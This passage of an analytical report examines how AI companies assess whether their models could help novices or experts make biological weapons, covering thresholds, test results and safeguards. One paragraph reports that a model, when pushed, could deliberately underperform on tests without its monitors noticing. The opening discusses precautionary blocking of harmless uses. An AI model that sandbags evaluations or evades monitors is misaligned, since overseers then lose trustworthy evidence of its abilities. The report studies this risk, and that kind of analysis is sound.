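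Precaution also burdens legitimate users, mainly students and biologists. About a third of what OpenAI's slower monitor flagged in difficult cases was harmless, and the company said it accepts some blocking of safe uses in order to catch more dangerous ones. That burden is justified if a model really could help a novice make a weapon that kills thousands of people, but a company that never moves beyond "cannot rule out" doesn't have to find out whether its model could.

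Anthropic has since put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as the first Anthropic assessed this way, under its 2026 policy. The change avoids some artificial precision, since the difference between 2.5 and 2.8 times a control group's score was never very meaningful. It also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a particular result should have triggered a particular safeguard.

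## Has any model met a threshold that concerns experts or states?

Several OpenAI models met the lowest expert threshold that any of the three companies has used. OpenAI rated them Medium in 2024 and early 2025 because they could help experts with known biological threats. Findings at higher thresholds have been negative. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 below Critical in biology, and Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 below its expert threshold. The evidence for these negative findings is indirect because it comes mostly from tests of models working alone, not from experiments with expert teams.

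### OpenAI's Medium models

In September 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, Medium for CBRN. It gave the same rating to the full o1 in December and to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. OpenAI concluded that these models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not think o1 could enable non-experts to make a weapon, since they would still lack laboratory skills. By the time it rated deep research, however, it thought its models were close to helping novices do so.

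The ratings had little practical effect because OpenAI could still release Medium models, but by assigning them, OpenAI acknowledged that a released model could help a trained person make a weapon.

When OpenAI dropped the Medium level in April 2025, it no longer had a level for recording how much its models helped experts. It did not need to show that the models had become less useful to them. Later models would very probably qualify for the old rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the smallest, as High in biology.

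OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides better evidence. To judge whether Astra could help novices, OpenAI compared it with experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, reasoning that a lack of practical know-how is one of a novice's main obstacles. For three of the tests, it set the cut-off at roughly the score that a fifth of experts would beat. Astra passed two of those three. On questions about procedures that are not available online, it scored 48.4%, against a cut-off of 36.4%. A model that finds mistakes better than most scientists with doctorates could presumably help many of them.

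Astra's result on the remaining test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The model answered 63.3% of 60 questions correctly, below the 80% cut-off. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating a model, which raises the score to 90%. Leaving out the refused questions gives about 86%, which is also above the cut-off. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution and said laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

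### Anthropic's findings before the revision

As its models improved, Anthropic became less confident that they were below CBRN-4. In May 2025, it ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4 but could not rule out the novice threshold. Six months later, it judged that Claude Opus 4.5 was also below CBRN-4, but wrote in the model's system card that this was less clear than it would like, partly because it did not fully understand which abilities the threat required. In February 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, which its policy would have forbidden if it had found that the model met CBRN-4.

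The doubt arose partly from the definition of CBRN-4. Anthropic could recruit junior biologists and watch them use a model, but it had no world-class state program to compare them with. These findings also date from the period when Karnofsky felt pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities.

Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 later that month, and it found that Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, was below the replacement too.

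### Did the May 2026 revision change any finding?

Anthropic's scarce-expertise wording took effect on May 26, 2026. The company published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 two days later and released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The revision could have changed a finding only if a model met one version of the threshold but not the other.

**Mythos Preview** was below the old threshold, and Anthropic says that, for the same reasons, it would not meet the new one.

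Anthropic judged **Opus 4.8** only under the new wording, but also considered it no more capable than Mythos Preview. If that is right, Opus 4.8 would have been below the old threshold as well, because a weaker or equal model cannot give more help. The comparison is less certain because Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests.

The revision may still have made Anthropic more confident in its finding, because the company no longer had to determine how much Opus 4.8 could speed up people who already had the necessary expertise.

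**Fable 5** is the hardest case. If it is more capable in biology than Mythos Preview, Anthropic can't rely on the comparison with that model. The Opus 4.8 system card came out before Fable 5, and Anthropic's one-line explanation of the revision doesn't mention any model, so neither shows whether Fable 5 would have met the old threshold.

The two weeks between the revision and the release do not settle the question either. Anthropic had been working on its threat models since at least February and could have finished in May regardless of what it planned to release in June. Crossing the threshold would also not have blocked the release under either wording. Anthropic could answer the question by judging Fable 5 under both versions and publishing its evidence on how much the model speeds up experts.

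### How OpenAI tests for Critical

Astra's Critical rating is for cybersecurity, and in biology OpenAI rated it only High. OpenAI thinks the main obstacles to a Critical biological threat include coming up with new ideas and designing a new pathogen. It tests for the design obstacle with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data:

- **Viral shells:** The model sees measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy and predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. A score of 1 means it ranked them perfectly.
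- **Protein changes:** The model sees how about half of 411 small changes affect a well-studied human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect.
- **Cell entry:** The model ranks how well parts of little-studied animal viruses work with cells from different mammals. The academics who collected the data used stand-ins that could not reproduce.
- **Evolution:** The model follows a 30-day experiment with viruses that infect bacteria and predicts which mutations will appear next. Lower scores are better.

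| Test | Cut-off for concern | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra version trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shells | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not stated |
| Protein changes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution | 9.40 or lower | Not stated | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four cut-offs, and it clearly outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, only on protein changes. Its shortfall on the evolution test is larger than it looks, because the score is probably an average of natural logarithms, as is usual for this kind of measure. If so, Astra assigned only about one-fortieth of the probability needed to reach the cut-off to the mutations that occurred.

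The cut-offs are much less reliable than the scores. OpenAI wrote that setting a cut-off was "difficult" for each of the three newest tests. It based these cut-offs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary, and expects to change them. It didn't say what it would conclude if a model passed one or two of the four tests.

OpenAI reasons that these tasks are easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the more dangerous ability. That makes sense for a model working alone, but the Critical threshold is about whether a model can enable an expert, who does not have to rely on the model's predictions. A team with a laboratory can test many candidates and use the model to plan the experiments, write the software and interpret the results. A model that predicts poorly could still shorten that work considerably.

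Two older tests show that a low score can mislead. In one, the model had to find the single protein among five similar candidates that would attach to a target. Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the zero may reflect how the model handled the format, for example by naming several candidates or none. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models attached to five targets.

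In the other test, Astra designed DNA sequences. Its designs beat those of a freely available tool only 11% of the time, far below the 90% cut-off. Software judged the designs, and OpenAI worried that a better score might mean only that a model had learned to copy the software's mistakes. OpenAI has retired both tests.

SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, found progress in other areas. A version of Astra trained not to refuse rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and reached 83% of the originals' performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That ability is relevant to experts, the people most likely to use such tools. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading the checks companies run on DNA orders, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

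### GPT-6.2 and the specialized models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again rates two models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports slightly worse results than before on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

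Mowshowitz worries partly that a model might notice it is being tested and deliberately do badly. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to do this, could do it without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz cites no evidence that GPT-6.2 deliberately did badly on biology tests, but the possibility is a problem for any finding based on low scores.

OpenAI tried several new methods on GPT-6.2, according to the system card, which Turner quotes. The most relevant to novel weapons was a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for dangerous ideas. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

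That is the most direct public evidence about the ideas obstacle, but OpenAI told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts to simulate an attacker who lacks specialized knowledge. The specialists who judged the answers had therefore asked their questions more like novices. An expert attacker would probably start with a half-formed idea and ask the model to improve it, which the pilot was not designed to test.

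OpenAI also tested whether the model could predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. With so few experiments, if a model made one yes-or-no prediction for each and got 15 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. In another test, the model had to invent methods for predicting biological data and received separate grades for novelty and accuracy.

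The company Sequitur Research ran the test closest to OpenAI's automation clause, which covers models that can make a biological threat without human help. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, a job that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded laboratory, so it resembled a state program more than most tests do. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so this test could not have moved the model to Critical by itself.

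SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no "distinct step change" in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Scores on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of highly specialized knowledge, fell from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and fell again for GPT-6.2 Astra. This test comes closest to measuring a leading specialist's knowledge, so the decline is mildly reassuring. But SecureBio excludes questions that a model refuses, and different models refuse different questions, which could explain part of the decline.

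The safeguards changed more than the abilities did. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier models at the same stage had refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The model's own refusals matter most when the user is an expert, because OpenAI may turn off the filters for vetted scientists, and an attacker could pose as one or steal an account.

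OpenAI's specialized life-sciences models are a harder test of the expert threshold, because they may help experts much more than novices. OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met the High threshold but not the Critical one. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) covers the same four prediction tasks OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The shared tasks make the models easier to compare, but they don't show how much a skilled biologist gains from the specialized one.

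### What would a Critical rating in biology change?

Astra's cybersecurity rating gives some idea of the precautions OpenAI might take if a model met such a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It also encrypted the model's weights, isolated its research systems and monitored every use of the model with tools. It released Astra two days after announcing the rating.

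Much of that work would also make it harder to steal a model that was dangerous in biology, which may be why Mowshowitz would worry more about the biology rating if the models were not already Critical in cybersecurity. Protections against misuse transfer less easily, because a filter built to detect attacks on software will not catch dangerous biology questions.

### What would Google's framework register?

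Google DeepMind has had no separate expert level since February 2025, so it would never have to announce that a model had crossed one. A model that mainly helps experts would meet the CCL or the TCL only if those experts had low or medium resources, so a model that mainly helped a state program or a rich private team would meet neither, however much it helped.

Google could respond to a danger that neither level covers, but its framework would not require it to. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, seemed to save time mainly for technically trained users. Google had to ask under the CCL whether the people who saved time were short of resources and how much harm would follow. With an expert threshold, it would have had to ask how much time the model saved and whether that made a worse weapon possible.

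Google might still notice such a model, since its staff could include a skilled, well-funded team in their test scenarios. But if they found it helped only that team, they would have no level to report under the published wording.

### Why is this so hard to judge?

OpenAI's cybersecurity finding rests on a direct demonstration, which the biology findings lack. To test Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI had it attack a well-protected browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws, combined them and took control of the computer running the browser. The team could see that the attack had worked, and it did no harm. A complete test of whether a model can help make a novel pathogen would require someone to make one, so companies have to test separate parts of the process with harmless substitutes and then guess whether the parts would work together.

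There are also very few people to compare a model with. Anthropic's threshold refers to a pool of specialists that may number in the hundreds, and only some of them would be willing and able to spend weeks testing an AI model. OpenAI surveyed 14 experts to set its cut-offs and relied on two to judge the model's ideas. If those two had disagreed, OpenAI would have had little basis for deciding who was right. Testers also have little time. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

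Novelty causes a different problem, because a test needs an answer key, and a task is not truly new if someone already knows the answer. OpenAI gets around this by using experiments that scientists have finished but not yet published, so the model cannot have read the results. This measures whether a model can predict something unfamiliar, but not whether it can choose a promising idea that nobody has had. To find out whether such an idea works, someone would have to try it, and nobody should do that with a dangerous pathogen.

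Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the details of its experts' search for dangerous ideas because the details could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but the public sees only a one-paragraph conclusion. Anthropic's risk reports are similarly hard to check. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the complete text with at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance could read it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.
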